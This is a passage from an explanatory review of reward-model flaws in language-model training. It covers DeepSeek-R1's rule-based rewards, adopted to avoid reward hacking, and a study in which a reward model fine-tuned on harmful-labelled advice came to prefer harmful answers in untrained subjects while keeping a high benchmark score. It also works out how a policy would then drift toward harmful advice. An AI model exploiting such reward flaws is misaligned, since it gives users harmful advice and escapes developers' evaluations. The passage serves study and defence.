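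The reweighting may account for only part of this. After each stage, the method also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of the time, resetting the penalty alone raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent. Because extreme weights make training unstable, the method flattens them by raising them to the power of 0.001. That step alone turns a weight of a million into about 1.014, so the comparisons count almost equally.

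*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes adapting the reward model during training using the policy's internal representations. All of these methods are less convenient than a frozen reward model. A developer who has downloaded only the reward model cannot use Ackermann and colleagues' method, because it needs the original comparisons and the probabilities that the original policy gave to each answer.

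### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid the problem by not using a learned reward model. DeepSeek did this for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics and programming, the reward came from comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code, and from checking the output's format.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several research projects, quotes DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding neural reward models. DeepSeek found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" when reinforcement learning runs at large scale. It also rejected reward models that score individual steps of reasoning, because steps are hard to define and to check for correctness, and because the reward model would need retraining as policies learned to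 exploit it.

DeepSeek still used learned rewards for part of its training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes a later stage that combined rules for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* calls it an open challenge to scale up reinforcement learning on complex tasks that no reliable reward model can evaluate.

In 2026, developers still use language models as judges where no hand-written checker exists, as Wang notes. Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing because no program can verify that a story is good. When a rule checks exactly what developers want, it is a safer fixed reward than a learned model because it is as accurate on a new policy's answers as on an old one's. But a rule that checks something slightly different can still be exploited, as the larger networks did with Pan and colleagues'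 traffic reward, even though it measured average speed perfectly.

### One flaw in many policies

If developers train ten policies on the same reward model, a fault in that model can affect all ten, and comparing the policies with one another may not reveal the fault.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show how broad such a fault can be and how easily a benchmark can miss it. They took a leading open reward model based on Llama 3.1 and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject, either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer labelled as better. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful answer higher in their test pairs. Afterwards, in seven subjects absent from the extra training, such as law and home safety, it scored the harmful answer higher 86 per cent of the time after the medical training and 97 per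 cent after the financial training.

The overall score on *RewardBench 2* fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 for one damaged reward model and 79.0 for the other. Both still scored higher than an undamaged reward model based on Qwen3, at 77.9, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked either of them over it. A control model, trained on medical pairs where both answers were sound but one was more polite, preferred harmful advice less than 10 per cent of the time overall. The damage therefore came mostly from the content of the extra training, not from its narrow subject.

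These results concern the reward models' preferences, not policies trained on them, but the mathematics of a KL penalty suggests what could follow. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty, and suppose harmful advice scores $\Delta$ points higher than sound advice. For the policy that maximises the penalised reward, the odds of harmful advice are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{harmful})}{\pi(\text{sound})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{harmful})}{\pi_0(\text{sound})}\; e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

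After the financial training, the average difference was 3.56 points. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of harmful advice rise by a factor of about 35. A policy that started by giving harmful advice in 1 per cent of its answers would end at 26 per cent, and one that started at 0.1 per cent would end at 3.4 per cent. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value that Wu and colleagues used, both would give harmful advice almost every time. The starting policy affects how often harmful advice appears, but every policy gives more of it than before.

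Other flaws may affect only some policies, as happened in Dou and colleagues' coding tests and in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world. A developer who tests a reward model on one policy and finds no problem may therefore have missed a flaw that the next policy will exploit.
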